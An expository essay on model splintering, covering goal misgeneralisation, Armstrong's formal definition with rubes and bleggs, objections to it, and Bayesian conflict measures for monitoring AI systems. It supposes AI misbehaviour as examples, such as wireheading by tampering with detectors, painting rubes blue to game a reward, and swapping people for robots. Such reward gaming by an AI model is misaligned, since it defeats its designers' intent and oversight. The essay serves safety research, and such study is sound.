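# Model Splintering: Detecting When a Model's Concepts Come Apart on New Inputs

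## What it means for a model's concepts to come apart

Model splintering happens when a concept or goal that is well defined in one model or setting breaks down because the model or setting changes. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, named it in 2020. It is a topic in AI safety, but people run into the same problem. They learn a word from a limited set of cases that fit several possible meanings, then meet a new case where the word applies under some of those meanings but not others. A machine-learning system has less to guide it in such a case, since it has only its training data and the biases built into its design. Much of the work on splintering is about whether the system could at least detect that this has happened.

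### The white cat

Suppose someone trains an image classifier only on correctly labelled photographs of black cats and white dogs, then shows it a white cat. At least two rules fit every training image. The classifier could go by species, or it could go by fur colour and label anything black a cat and anything white a dog. These rules give opposite answers for the white cat.

Each of these rules is a *hypothesis*, one complete rule or explanation that fits the training data and makes predictions about new inputs. Colour and ear shape are *features*, properties that a model can represent and use. The white cat produces a *conflict* between hypotheses, because rules that fit the training data equally well disagree about it. The training set also has *underspecification*, meaning that it fits several hypotheses that make different predictions on other inputs. This is true whether or not a white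 cat ever appears, but a conflict requires an actual input on which the hypotheses disagree.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply the idea to a whole training process, which they call underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on fresh data from the same source as the training data. Ordinary testing measures only this performance, so it cannot distinguish the predictors, and which one training produces may depend on something as trivial as the random seed. They distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which the wrong feature predicts better during training than the intended rule does. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they judge cancerous. In the cat and dog case, by contrast, the intended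 rule fits the training data as well as the wrong one.

Researchers have tested the cat and dog case in experiments. *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) describes sorting a public collection of pet photographs by hand into one set of bright dogs and dark cats and another of dark dogs and bright cats, with a separate set for awkward cases such as dalmatians. In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) trained a network on dark cats and light dogs. It scored 93.92% on test images of the same kind, 69.40% on the ordinary mixture of colours and 45.78% on light cats and dark dogs. A second network, trained on the ordinary mixture, scored between 89% and 93% on all three. Penzel and Denzler also used an image-editing model to darken a dog's fur step by step, which changed the first network's prediction but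 not the second's. Darkening the background changed neither prediction.

A pure colour rule would get nearly all the reversed images wrong, while a pure species rule would get nearly all of them right. The network's 45.78% result falls between the two, so it was presumably using some blend. "Species or colour" is a human description of what the data permit, and a trained network need not contain either rule in pure form.

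*Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (2021) varied the share of dark dogs in steps of ten percent, and notes that the signals for species and colour are indistinguishable at 0% and 100%. *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (2022) describes the task as almost unsolvable from image-level labels when species and colour are fully correlated. It therefore trained on 685 images of white cats and black dogs alongside 3,425 with the usual pairing of species and colour. Earlier work avoided this difficulty by using colour labels for individual pixels, which amounts to telling the system which feature to ignore.

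The white cat is also *out of distribution*, meaning it was drawn from a different source than the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides such inputs into covariate shifts, where the existing labels still apply, and semantic shifts, which bring in a class the model has no label for. The white cat is a covariate shift, while an airplane shown to the same classifier is a semantic shift.

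When a system acts instead of labelling, learning the wrong rule means learning the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on reward that keep their skills in a new setting but use them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) stresses that it can happen even when the designers specified the goal correctly, just as a classifier can learn the wrong rule from correctly labelled images.

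Training may fail to separate two concepts even if they differ on a few training inputs. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a mouse searching mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" usually require the same moves. Let α be the share of training mazes in which they require different moves, and let ε be how far a policy's average reward can fall below the best possible and still count as good enough. Rewards run from 0 to 1. A mouse that goes to the corner loses nothing in the ordinary mazes and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, its policy counts as good enough. Similarly, a few white cats among thousands of black ones may not change what a model learns.

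### Armstrong's term, and what became of it

The word "splintering" dates from an August 2020 post, which *Concept extrapolation key posts*, an index to the series, lists as the original on the subject. In it, Armstrong examined the move from one imperfect model to another. Someone phrases a good idea for making an AI safe in the terms of one model of the world, and then the AI or its makers adopt a different model in which those terms no longer refer to anything definite. He studied this change rather than how far either model is from a perfect one, partly because nobody has a perfect model or, in ethics, even a good sketch of one. The post also gives a formal definition based on features and probabilities.

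"Model splintering" at first covered several ideas, which Armstrong and his collaborator Rebecca Gorman separated into four terms in a later post. Model splintering happens when features and concepts that are valid in one world-model break down in the move to another. Value splintering is the special case in which a reward, preference or goal becomes invalid as a result. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept from the setting in which an agent learned it to a wider one. It is called value extrapolation when the concept is a value or a goal.

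*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the definition of death to illustrate concept splintering, value splintering, and the extrapolation of each. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because the other features of death always followed. The concept splintered when surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart during an operation the patient would survive. A police AI still using the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons, which is value splintering. Redefining death as brain death extrapolates the concept, and giving the new definition to an AI charged with preventing deaths extrapolates the value. In their view, nearly every human concept outside mathematics is a label for a bundle of correlated features, and the label works only as long as those features stay correlated.

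Concepts differ considerably in how they change when they are extended to new situations. In Newton's physics, for example, mass is a single number that measures a body's resistance to acceleration, whatever the body's speed. In special relativity, two quantities could be called mass: the rest mass *m*, which does not change with speed, and the relativistic mass *m*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *v* is the body's speed and *c* the speed of light. For an airliner they differ by less than one part in a trillion, but at 87% of the speed of light the relativistic mass is about double the rest mass. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong was asked whether physicists could have carried concepts such as energy and inertial mass into relativity in many ways, and he answered "No, not really". He thought physics tends to leave an old concept with one clear successor,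 though he allowed that physicists may have discarded rivals along the way. That seems to have happened with mass. The philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend went further and denied that Newton's "mass" and Einstein's are the same concept at all.

Honour is a messier example. Armstrong's slides, *“Generalised” models*, put moral convictions such as "Honour is vital" alongside changes in physical theory. The word has covered reputation, a code of conduct, chastity, vengeance and personal integrity, and people in a society where these went together would have thought of honour as one definite thing. Armstrong asked how badly it would have gone if Homer had programmed an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. He rejected the answer that Homer should have used our concepts, because ours will splinter too. No measurement can settle which of these meanings should keep the name "honour",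 so somebody has to choose.

### Holtman's objection

Koen Holtman, who had been modelling related failures in AI agents, introduced the example of black cats and white dogs in a comment on the 2020 post. He used it to dispute the link Armstrong drew between splintering and out-of-distribution inputs. When the classifier meets a white cat, its features, labels and learned probabilities stay the same. The input is out of distribution, but splintering, as Armstrong had formalised it, requires a learning system to revise its own features. Most deep neural networks never literally do this, because their design fixes the set of features and learning changes only the parameters. Holtman was also willing to treat the two cases as one phenomenon with two causes, in which case some of Armstrong's proposed measures would detect both and others only the self-revision.

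*Reward splintering for AI design* gives a clear example of splintering caused by a change in the AI itself. An AI receives reward when people click "I'm happy with that interaction". Later it develops a new feature, whether the person smiles, and finds that smiles and clicks coincide almost perfectly in its old data. The outside world hasn't changed, but the AI can now interpret its reward as being for either clicks or smiles. This ambiguity does no harm until the AI meets people who smile and leave without filling in the survey, or bored people who click at random. So the two causes of splintering can act in sequence, with the new feature introducing a second hypothesis about the reward and new inputs then making the two hypotheses conflict.

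Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, given that lessons from one situation might carry over to the other. Holtman answered that the two problems are prevented in different ways. A designer can guard against strange inputs by improving the agent's environment or by having the agent detect when that environment drifts away from the training data. To prevent bad revisions, the designer has to change the learning system so that dangerous ones become less likely. Holtman conceded that once either problem has occurred, the remedies may be much the same, such as switching the agent off. Armstrong was concerned with that later stage, and thought that an agent that suspects it is in such a situation needs some way of handling it, whatever the cause, preferably without being turned off. Two years later, on AXRP, he placed everything from a repainted car to a wholesale change of ontology (the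 basic inventory of things a model recognises) on one continuum.

Both positions seem right about the stage each one addresses. But Holtman's distinction matters for detection as well as prevention, because a monitor that checks only for unusual inputs will miss a revision an AI makes while rereading old data.

### Three tasks

Handling a splintered concept involves three tasks: noticing that an input is new, noticing that hypotheses conflict about it, and deciding which hypothesis the designers meant. Success at one task does little to guarantee success at the others.

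The repainted car is a new input that causes no conflict. Suppose a classifier trained on cars in a dozen colours is given one in a thirteenth. A sensitive enough detector would flag the car as new, but no rule that survived training depended on a car's colour, so every surviving rule gives the same answer. Armstrong called this a trivial extrapolation. An unfamiliar coat did cause a conflict for the cats, and the difference is due entirely to what had varied during training.

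Hypotheses can also give different answers on an input that doesn't look unusual. The classifier has seen many cats and a lot of white fur. If it has learned to classify by colour, it will probably represent a white cat much like the white dogs it has seen, and label it confidently. The mouse's mazes are a clearer example, because a maze with the cheese away from the corner can be within the training distribution but rare.

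*Novelty detection*, which flags an input for being unlike the training data whether or not hypotheses disagree about it, is therefore a poor substitute for conflict detection. It is also unreliable at detecting novelty. Li and colleagues trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by their distance from familiar features. The detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because training had not required the network to learn what separates a dog from a cat. Detectors that rely on the model's uncertainty also did badly, accepting on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images across 14 image models when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

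Uncertainty is also different from conflict, which is a disagreement between hypotheses. In the same study, models were markedly uncertain about photographs containing several objects, although these came from the same source as the training data. A single hypothesis can be uncertain about such a photograph because two labels fit it, while hypotheses can conflict even when each is confident. Holtman generally favored uncertainty measures but warned that they would not catch every bad situation. Armstrong replied that he saw detection as a matter of degree.

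The original training data cannot show which hypothesis was meant, because it does not distinguish between the hypotheses in question. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as a few labelled white cats or a person who explains that colour doesn't count. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reward signal that stays reliable in mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases. Armstrong distinguished cases where people know what they want but have not said it in enough detail, which more feedback can resolve, from cases where the preference itself is undefined beyond familiar situations, as with honour. In the second kind of case, an AI that stops to ask may find that the person has no answer yet.

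## Red cubes and blue eggs: a formal definition of splintering

Rubes and bleggs are imaginary objects. A rube is a smooth red cube that contains palladium, and a blegg is a furred blue egg that contains vanadium and glows in the dark. Eliezer Yudkowsky invented them for a story about sorting objects in a factory, which he recalls in *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*. Armstrong reused them to define splintering formally. They suit this purpose because a sorter who has seen only ordinary rubes and bleggs could sort them correctly by colour, shape, texture or glow alone.

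### Models and refinements

Armstrong wanted a definition of "model" broad enough to cover gas laws, general relativity and the decision processes used in machine learning. In all of these, knowing some facts lets you deduce others, at least with some probability. He therefore defined a model as M = {F, E, Q}.

F is the set of features. Each feature has a label and a set of possible values. The possible values of "temperature", for example, are the positive numbers. A feature can also have several values at once or none, as white light has several frequencies and no height. E is the set of environments, meaning the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to hold. For Newtonian mechanics, E excludes speeds close to that of light. Q is a probability distribution that gives Q(E₁ | E₂), the probability that the environment belongs to the set E₁ given that it belongs to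 E₂. In a model of a gas, Q determines the temperature from the pressure, the volume and the amount of gas.

The labels have no meaning of their own. Temperature and frequency are both sets of positive numbers, and the set labeled "temperature" behaves like temperature only because Q relates it to pressure and volume in the right way.

A *refinement* is a new model, M′ = {F′, E′, Q′}, that covers every situation the old one covered and is at least as good there. To compare the two, Armstrong used a map q, which takes environments in some part of E′, called E₀′, to environments in E. The map has to reach every environment in E, or the new model would have lost some of the old one's territory. It also translates the new model's predictions into the old model's terms:

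Q₀′(E₁ | E₂) = Q′(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂))

Here q⁻¹(E₁) is the set of new environments that q maps into E₁. M′ is a refinement of M if Q₀′ is at least as good as Q. Armstrong left open the standard for "good", which could be accuracy, simplicity or a mixture of the two.

For one mole of any gas in a one-litre container at 300 kelvin, the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, gives a pressure of 24.9 bar. The van der Waals equation corrects for the volume of the molecules and the attraction between them, both of which vary from gas to gas. It gives about 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide and 25.5 bar for helium. In Armstrong's simplified version, the new model has one extra feature, the volume that a mole of the molecules occupies, and q discards it. The single old environment "one mole in one litre at 300 kelvin" therefore corresponds to many new ones, one for each kind of gas. The new model counts as a refinement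 because its predictions, averaged over the gases, are at least as accurate as the ideal law's.

Changing models has not yet caused splintering for goals about pressure. If an AI's goal is to keep a tank below 30 bar, that goal means the same thing in both models, because pressure is a feature of both and plays the same role in each.

### Carrying a reward into a new model

Let R be a reward function defined on the old model's features. A *refactoring* of R is a reward function R′, written in the new model's features, that agrees with R wherever the old model applied. In symbols, R′(e) = R(q(e)) for every environment e in E₀′. The equation doesn't restrict R′ outside E₀′.

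Suppose a sorting AI starts with two features, colour and texture, and Q tells it that an object is red exactly when it is smooth. Its reward counts the red objects. Then it refines its model by adding shape and luminance. If E₀′ contains only ordinary rubes and bleggs, "count red" is a refactoring of the original reward, but so are "count smooth", "count cubes" and "count dark". So is any weighted sum of the four whose weights add up to 1. Armstrong's example of such a sum is

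cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red

where each word stands for 1 if the object has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A rube has all four properties and scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1. A blegg has none of them and scores 0. On the training objects this reward is indistinguishable from "count red", although it gives redness a negative weight.

The rules come apart on objects that mix the features:

| Object | Count red | Count smooth | Weighted sum |
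|---|---|---|---|
| Rube | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred, dark cube | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Red, furred, dark egg | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the red, furred, dark cube, the weighted sum is 1 + 0 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. The blue cube scores twice as much as a real rube, so an AI that maximised this reward would paint rubes blue. The egg in the last row comes from Armstrong's slides, where it also contains vanadium and is placed between the two categories, with a question mark above it.

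A wrong weight can stay harmless, but only as long as the correlations in Q hold. Suppose the AI sees an object only through a camera that shows its colour. If the object is red, Q implies that it is also a smooth, dark cube, so the expected score is still 1 and the AI classifies it correctly. But if half of the red objects turned out to be furred, glowing eggs, which score −1, the expected score of a red object would drop to 0.

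Adding shape and luminance did not splinter the reward, because the refactorings agree on every object that could appear. A finer sense of colour, in which some rubes are reddish-purple and some bleggs bluish-purple, would not splinter it either, as long as colour still matched the other features. But a single red, furred cube among a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs would splinter it, because "count red" and "count smooth" would then disagree about an object that can appear.

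The full definition uses *natural* refactorings. A refactoring is natural if it agrees with R, at least approximately, wherever the old model applied, and if it can be defined simply in terms of R and the new features, which must be simple themselves. A refinement splinters R if R has no natural refactoring in the new model or has several that differ substantially. The definition extends from rewards to concepts if you treat a feature as a reward that equals 1 when the feature is present. A feature then splinters when that reward does, and a model splinters when any of its features does.

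### Why the search has to start from training

Plain refactoring is transitive. If R′ is a refactoring of R, and R″ is a refactoring of R′, then R″ is a refactoring of R, because you can substitute one equation into the other. Natural refactoring is not transitive, so if an AI updates its model more than once, the final model may not be a natural refactoring of the original, even if each update was a natural refactoring of the model before it.

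Suppose that in training every red object is a cube and every blue object is an egg, while in the wider world colour and shape are independent. An AI trained to count red objects recognises only colour until after it has moved into the wider world, so it can extend its reward function there in only one way, by counting red objects. When it later learns to recognise shapes, its reward function already assigns 1 to red eggs and 0 to blue cubes. "Count cubes" doesn't fit those values, so "count red" is again the only natural extension, and the AI finds no ambiguity at either step.

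If the AI instead compares its final model directly with its model of the training environment, it can see that the reward has splintered, because "count red" and "count cubes" gave the same rewards in training but give different ones in the wider world. The AI missed this when it went step by step because it scored red eggs and blue cubes using its own earlier guess, then treated those scores as evidence of what its designers wanted. Armstrong concluded that an AI should check for splintering relative to its model of the training environment, not its most recent reward function.

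This helps with features that nobody noticed in training. Suppose the AI learns to sort rubes from bleggs by their outward features, and only later discovers that the objects have metal inside. All the rubes in its training set contained palladium and all the bleggs vanadium, but many rubes elsewhere contain vanadium. The training reward might have been for palladium rather than outward features. The AI can therefore detect that it has left its training distribution, even though neither it nor its human supervisor was thinking about metal during training. If the factory wants the objects for their metal, this difference matters most.

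The method requires the AI to be able to find out what the training objects contained. If it kept only photographs of them, it may never learn whether metal content was correlated with colour. It would then have a new feature but no record of how that feature related to the reward.

Some features didn't vary in training. In Armstrong's example, an AI that learned to tell happy people from sad ones might replace people with cheerful humanoid robots, since all the people in its training data were equally non-robotic. He considered penalizing unfamiliarity with a term based on log Q(e), which becomes more negative as an environment becomes less likely under the training model. An environment with a probability of one in a thousand would get −6.9. He thought this almost certainly too restrictive. If time is one of the features, for example, everything the AI does after training is unprecedented.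 He proposed letting some features, such as time, vary freely, though each one gives the AI another way to go wrong.

Armstrong also suggested using splintering to check people's interpretations of an AI. Two sorters can agree about every rube and blegg in training even if one uses colour and shape and the other uses texture and luminance. Similarly, people might conclude that an image classifier recognises pandas by white hair on the body and black hair on the arms. They could give it labelled examples of that pattern, only to confirm that the pattern and the classifier's "panda" category match on familiar images. If someone later shows it a picture of a gibbon doctored to pass as a panda, the category and the pattern no longer match, and the system can report that the human interpretation has failed.

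### When the detector and the world separate

*Wireheading* is when an AI takes control of how its success is measured and neglects what the measurement was for. The formalism treats it as another case of splintering. Armstrong gave the sorting AI ten features. Five describe the objects themselves (colour, shape, texture, luminance and metal), and five describe what its detectors report about them. In training the detectors work properly, so the two sets match, and the reward could equally be for sorting real rubes or for getting the detectors to report rubes. The two rewards differ once the AI's model includes situations where a detector can be wrong or the AI can tamper with it. The AI can then flag the risk of wireheading and ask which reward was intended, or follow a built-in rule against wireheading.

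On AXRP, Armstrong said that the wireheading explanation always fits the training data best, because the reward was computed from the signal, and this favours the detector hypothesis. If a detector misread one rube in a thousand during training, "maximise the reading" would fit the rewards perfectly and "sort real rubes" would be slightly off. A test that kept only perfect fits would discard the intended goal and find no conflict, so the definition allows approximate agreement. Armstrong believed, without having proved it, that the intended goal would still be among the better candidates. His example was an AI trained on videos of happy people. Human happiness fits that data slightly worse than the videos do, but much better than stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. He also gave about a 40% chance that someone could define wireheading with a formula that makes little reference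 to human values, which would let an AI rule it out directly.

### How much work "natural" has to do

Without the word "natural", the definition would make everything splinter. Suppose the only new object is an ordinary rube that contains palladium. "Count red objects" and "count red objects except this one" are both refactorings of the old reward, but they disagree about the new rube, so the reward would splinter even though nothing unusual has happened. It would also splinter if the training set stayed the same for a few more seconds, because another refactoring counts red objects until noon and blue ones afterwards.

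The problem is a version of a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He called an object "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language, because in a language where "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" are basic words, the definition of "green" needs a date.

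Armstrong's formalism has the same difficulty, because how simple a refactoring is depends on which features the AI has. His example was an AI that gains a new feature for heat, which could record either the temperature or its difference from a standard value. A rule that is short when written with one of these features may be awkward with the other. He acknowledged that "simple" and the two approximate comparisons were caveats in his definition, and suggested measuring degrees of naturalness and splintering instead of using a yes-or-no test.

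Strange exceptions are also sometimes right. Suppose the factory manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. The correct rule for a sorting robot is then "sort every rube and blegg except those two", but naturalness is supposed to exclude rules of this form. A person would find the exception reasonable because the two objects are on display for visitors. An AI whose model has no features for display cases or visitors would extend its reward the natural way and take the two objects out to sort them.

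*Reward splintering for AI design* replaces some of the vague words with numbers. Each candidate reward r gets a weight

f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r))

where d measures how far r departs from the true rewards on the training data, and c measures how complex r is. If an arbitrary exception adds 10 to a rule's complexity, the rule's weight falls by a factor of about 22,000. Let m(r) be the most reward, as measured by r, that the AI could expect if it set out to maximise r. The degree of splintering is then

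Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r)

The first term adds up the best the AI can do for each candidate when it optimizes for that candidate alone. The second is the best total it can reach across all candidates with a single policy. The difference can't be negative, because no policy can do better for a candidate than the one optimized for it.

For example, suppose the AI can make only one object, and "count red" and "count smooth" each have a weight of 0.5. If the only options are a red, furred cube and a blue, smooth one, the AI can score 1 on either rule alone, so the first term is 1. But neither object satisfies both rules, so the second term is 0.5, and the degree of splintering is 0.5. If the AI can also make a rube, which satisfies both, the second term rises to 1 and the splintering falls to 0.

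The two rules still disagree about furred cubes in that last case. So the measure detects a disagreement only when it forces the AI to choose between satisfying one candidate and satisfying another. An AI that had settled on "count red" would have no reason to prefer the rube to the red, furred cube, and a measure of 0 would not reveal this. The measure makes more sense for an AI that is trying to satisfy all the candidates at once.

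### The blockchain objection

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pressed Armstrong on the same weakness in an interview. His example was the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps growing, so on almost any day it is longer than it has ever been. Any concept can be extrapolated so that it stays the same when the next block is added, or so that it reverses at that point. Filan asked whether this meant that splintering was happening all the time.

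Armstrong agreed that the space of possible extrapolations is always huge and growing, but said that the space of useful and acceptable ones is not. Filan then asked how an AI could tell the difference. A new feature may be irrelevant, like the length of the blockchain, or extremely important, like whether somebody has switched off everyone's consciousness. People see immediately which is which, but they do so using their own values, which are what the AI is supposed to be learning.

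One of Armstrong's suggestions was to combine the candidate extrapolations cautiously, giving each some weight. Filan offered a counterexample about his bank balance. One extrapolation of his preferences is that he always wants it to be high, and another is that he wants it to be high until the blockchain reaches a certain length and low afterwards. Past that length, the two are directly opposed, so no compromise is possible. Armstrong conceded that cautious combination was a placeholder, and that it fails for values that are strictly opposed. But if Filan really had such a preference, there should be some evidence of it in what he said or did. Without it, an AI should ignore the flip, just as scientists ignore grue.

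Filan asked what would make the AI ignore it. Armstrong mentioned the added complexity, but didn't want to rely on that. He put more weight on *meta-preferences*, people's preferences about their own preferences. If asked, people would generally say they don't want their values to reverse when the blockchain reaches some length, and an AI could take this into account. He also thought programmers could write a rule against arbitrary reversals by hand. That would put a human value judgement into the code, but programmers already do this. For instance, when they treat lists as a sign of clickbait, they rely on a view about which articles are bad for their readers.

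Armstrong also argued that odd extrapolations would tend to cancel out. If you usually value human life at X, then for every candidate on which you suddenly value it at 0, there is another on which you suddenly value it at 2X, and the two average to X. Filan objected that a candidate that keeps the value at X and one that flips it to −X average to zero, which would leave the AI indifferent to everything. Armstrong answered that a long record of valuing life at about the same level makes departures in either direction equally unlikely, and compared the problem to that of induction in science. Filan took this to mean that the AI needs a prior, a set of starting probabilities over possible concepts.

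Filan seems to be right. The odd candidates cancel only if they are spread evenly around "no change", and choosing to centre them there assumes that the blockchain doesn't matter. That judgement could come from complexity or from meta-preferences, but neither is in the formal definition, so the definition can't separate a meaningful conflict from a silly one by itself. Science works despite the same gap, so the objection doesn't show that the approach must fail. But any working detector of splintering needs some outside guidance about which differences count.

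### The category-theory version

Armstrong later rebuilt the formalism using category theory, which studies structures through the connections between them. A category consists of objects and arrows, or *morphisms*, and an arrow from X to Y followed by one from Y to Z always gives an arrow from X to Z. In *Generalised models as a category*, the objects are models, and a morphism is a relation r that pairs environments in one model with environments in another. The relation must also fit the two models' probabilities, Q₀ and Q₁. If A is any set of environments in the first model, and r(A) is everything that r pairs with it in the second, then Q₀(A) ≤ Q₁(r(A)), and the same must hold in the other direction. When both conditions hold, the two models are always partial views of a single underlying model that has the features of both.

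Newtonian mechanics and relativity don't meet these conditions, because they disagree slightly even at low speeds. To allow for such cases, Armstrong defined a distance, L(r), as the smallest total change to the two models' probabilities that would make them compatible. A distance of zero means the models could describe the same reality. Suppose two models sort objects into the same two kinds, and rubes make up 50% of objects in one model and 60% in the other. Changing the first model's figure to 60% raises one probability by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1, so L(r) is 0.2.

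That does not mean a reward carries over. The AI from earlier noticed only colour in training and saw equal numbers of red and blue objects. Its final model also has equal numbers of each colour, with cubes and eggs equally common in both. Red objects make up half of the old model, and red cubes and red eggs each make up a quarter of the new one, so the probabilities match exactly and L(r) is 0. L(r) measures disagreement about facts, so it can be 0 even though the reward has splintered between redness and cubeness.

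Armstrong also proposed a measure of how closely a model's features are tied together. It is the sum of the features' individual entropies, or uncertainties, minus their joint entropy. For a toy gas whose pressure and volume each take whole-number values from 1 to 4, and whose temperature is their product, he calculated about 3.08 bits. For rubes and bleggs in equal numbers, each of the four outward features has an entropy of 1 bit. Their joint entropy is also 1 bit, because any one feature determines the rest, so the measure is 4 − 1 = 3 bits. If colour becomes independent while the other three features still determine one another, the joint entropy rises to 2 bits and the measure falls to 4 − 2 = 2 bits. A fall therefore shows that the features have become less closely tied, but not which of them the designers cared about.

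Armstrong's slides list several weaknesses of this version. Features don't fit well into the category theory, and neither do improvements to Q that leave the features and environments unchanged. As a result, moves from one model to another are not so easy to understand, although the formalism was meant to help with exactly that.

*Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* (2022), by a category theorist, reached a similar conclusion. It argued that Armstrong had not settled which transformations count as morphisms, and that until he did, category theory could prove very little about them. A relation specifies only whether two environments are compatible, whereas the models use probabilities. The paper suggested replacing relations with morphisms that are joint probability distributions over the features of both models, from which you could recover each model's own distribution.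 This may not work when Q leaves some probabilities undefined. The theorist hoped that the right morphisms would lead to theorems showing when a way of updating a model is guaranteed to be safe, and others showing when no such guarantee is possible.

Armstrong told AXRP that he didn't know whether the formalism was useful "except as a thinking tool". It achieved his aim of expressing every change of ontology, however strange, in one mathematical language. But it was so general that he could easily construct toy worlds in which extrapolating a concept succeeds and others in which it fails. He thought that finding out which of these the real world resembles was much more a task for experiments than for theory.

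## A Bayesian network that reports conflicting evidence

Armstrong's formal model closely resembles a *Bayesian network*, a graph of named variables with explicit probabilities for how each depends on the others. The network's variables correspond to his features F, and its probabilities to Q. Engineers have built such networks for diagnosis and fault-finding since the 1980s, and since 1990 they have had a simple formula for detecting conflicts between pieces of evidence.

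In a small network for the rube factory, the variable "kind" is either rube or blegg, with equal probability, and arrows run from it to colour and texture. Rubes are red and smooth and bleggs are blue and furred, except that each feature comes out wrong about one time in 200. If an object is red and furred, its colour favours "rube" exactly as strongly as its texture favours "blegg", so the network gives each kind a probability of 0.5, the same as before anyone examined the object. From that output alone, you can't tell an unexamined object from one with strong evidence for both kinds. *Analyses in Bayesian Networks*, a set of lecture slides from Aalborg University, warns about this kind of cancellation.

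### Jensen's conflict measure

The formula comes from Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*. HUGIN is a program for calculating with Bayesian networks. They reasoned that correct findings from a case the model covers should support one another, so they should be more probable together than they would be if they were unrelated. For findings e₁ to eₜ, the measure is

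conf(e₁, …, eₜ) = log₂ [ Pr(e₁) × … × Pr(eₜ) / Pr(e₁, …, eₜ) ]

The top of the fraction is the probability the findings would have if they were independent, and the bottom is the probability the network gives them. A positive value indicates a possible conflict.

In the factory, Pr(red) = Pr(furred) = 0.5, so the joint probability would be 0.25 if the two were independent. In the network, the joint probability is only 0.005. Dividing the independent value by the actual one gives a ratio of 50, so conf is about +5.6 bits. Red and smooth have a joint probability of 0.495, so the ratio is about 0.505 and conf is about −1 bit.

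The measure can also be split into parts to show which pieces of evidence conflict. Suppose the network also includes shape, with the same error rate, and the object is a red, furred cube. The total is again about +5.6. Red and cube agree, which contributes −1, and the conflict between that pair and the fur contributes +6.6. The network now gives "rube" a probability of 99.5%, because two of the three features indicate a rube. So a network can give an answer a probability close to 1 even when conf shows that one piece of evidence conflicts with the rest.

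Findings can be rare without conflicting. Suppose one object in a thousand is a golden sphere, and no other object is gold or spherical. A detector that flags improbable inputs would flag them all. But the two findings imply each other, so conf is log₂(0.001 × 0.001 / 0.001), or about −10, which indicates no conflict. The measure therefore avoids one weakness of novelty detection.

Jensen and colleagues illustrated it with a burglar alarm. Mr. Holmes's alarm is prone to go off in earthquakes, so he installs a seismometer, which responds both to tremors and to people walking around the house. His neighbour calls to say the alarm is sounding, but the seismometer reads zero, though either a burglar or an earthquake should have moved it. Ordinary updating gives new probabilities for both causes, but these don't show that anything is wrong. The conf value is 4.5, so the two findings are about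 23 times less likely to occur together than if they were independent.

Holmes still has to decide whether the data are faulty or the case is just unusual. Suppose his network also includes floods, with a probability of one in a thousand, and a flood could explain both findings. The conflict is still 4.5. But for any hypothesis H in the network,

conf(e₁, …, eₜ, H) = conf(e₁, …, eₜ) − log₂ [ Pr(H | e₁, …, eₜ) / Pr(H) ]

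so a hypothesis explains the conflict away if the findings raise its probability by enough. Here they raise the log-probability of a flood by 5.6 bits, which is more than 4.5. When Holmes looks out of the window and sees heavy rain, the probability of a flood rises to 0.84.

Jensen and colleagues also used the measure to find a real mistake. They tested it on part of MUNIN, a large network for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders, and asked the person who had built the model for a complete set of findings from a healthy thumb muscle. The findings should have agreed with one another, but conf was 23.3. By following the local values through the network, they traced the conflict to a few findings, and the model builder recognised that he had given one as 200 microvolts instead of 540. With the correct value, conf fell to −1.5. Typical findings for a muscle disease gave strongly negative values.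 Combining a healthy patient's findings with the assumption that the patient had the disease produced a conflict again.

These demonstrations cover only a handful of cases, so they don't give an error rate. Jensen and colleagues also acknowledged that they didn't yet know how to interpret the size of a positive value. A positive value also doesn't identify the cause of the conflict. It could be a bad measurement, but *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* points out that data can also conflict with a model's starting probabilities, with the form it assumes for the data, or with its structure.

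### Monitoring a black box

*Conflict Detection for Normative Monitoring of Black-Box Systems* (Onnes, Dastani and Renooij, 2023) proposes using a Bayesian network to monitor an AI system without seeing inside it. One example is a medical system used in many hospitals, which may be accurate in general but give the wrong advice for a particular patient because of a local protocol or a fact about the patient that isn't among its inputs. Experts would write the network, called the *normative model*, to describe acceptable behaviour in that setting. It contains the AI system's inputs and output, plus variables for the context. A monitor enters each input and output into this network and raises a flag if they don't fit.

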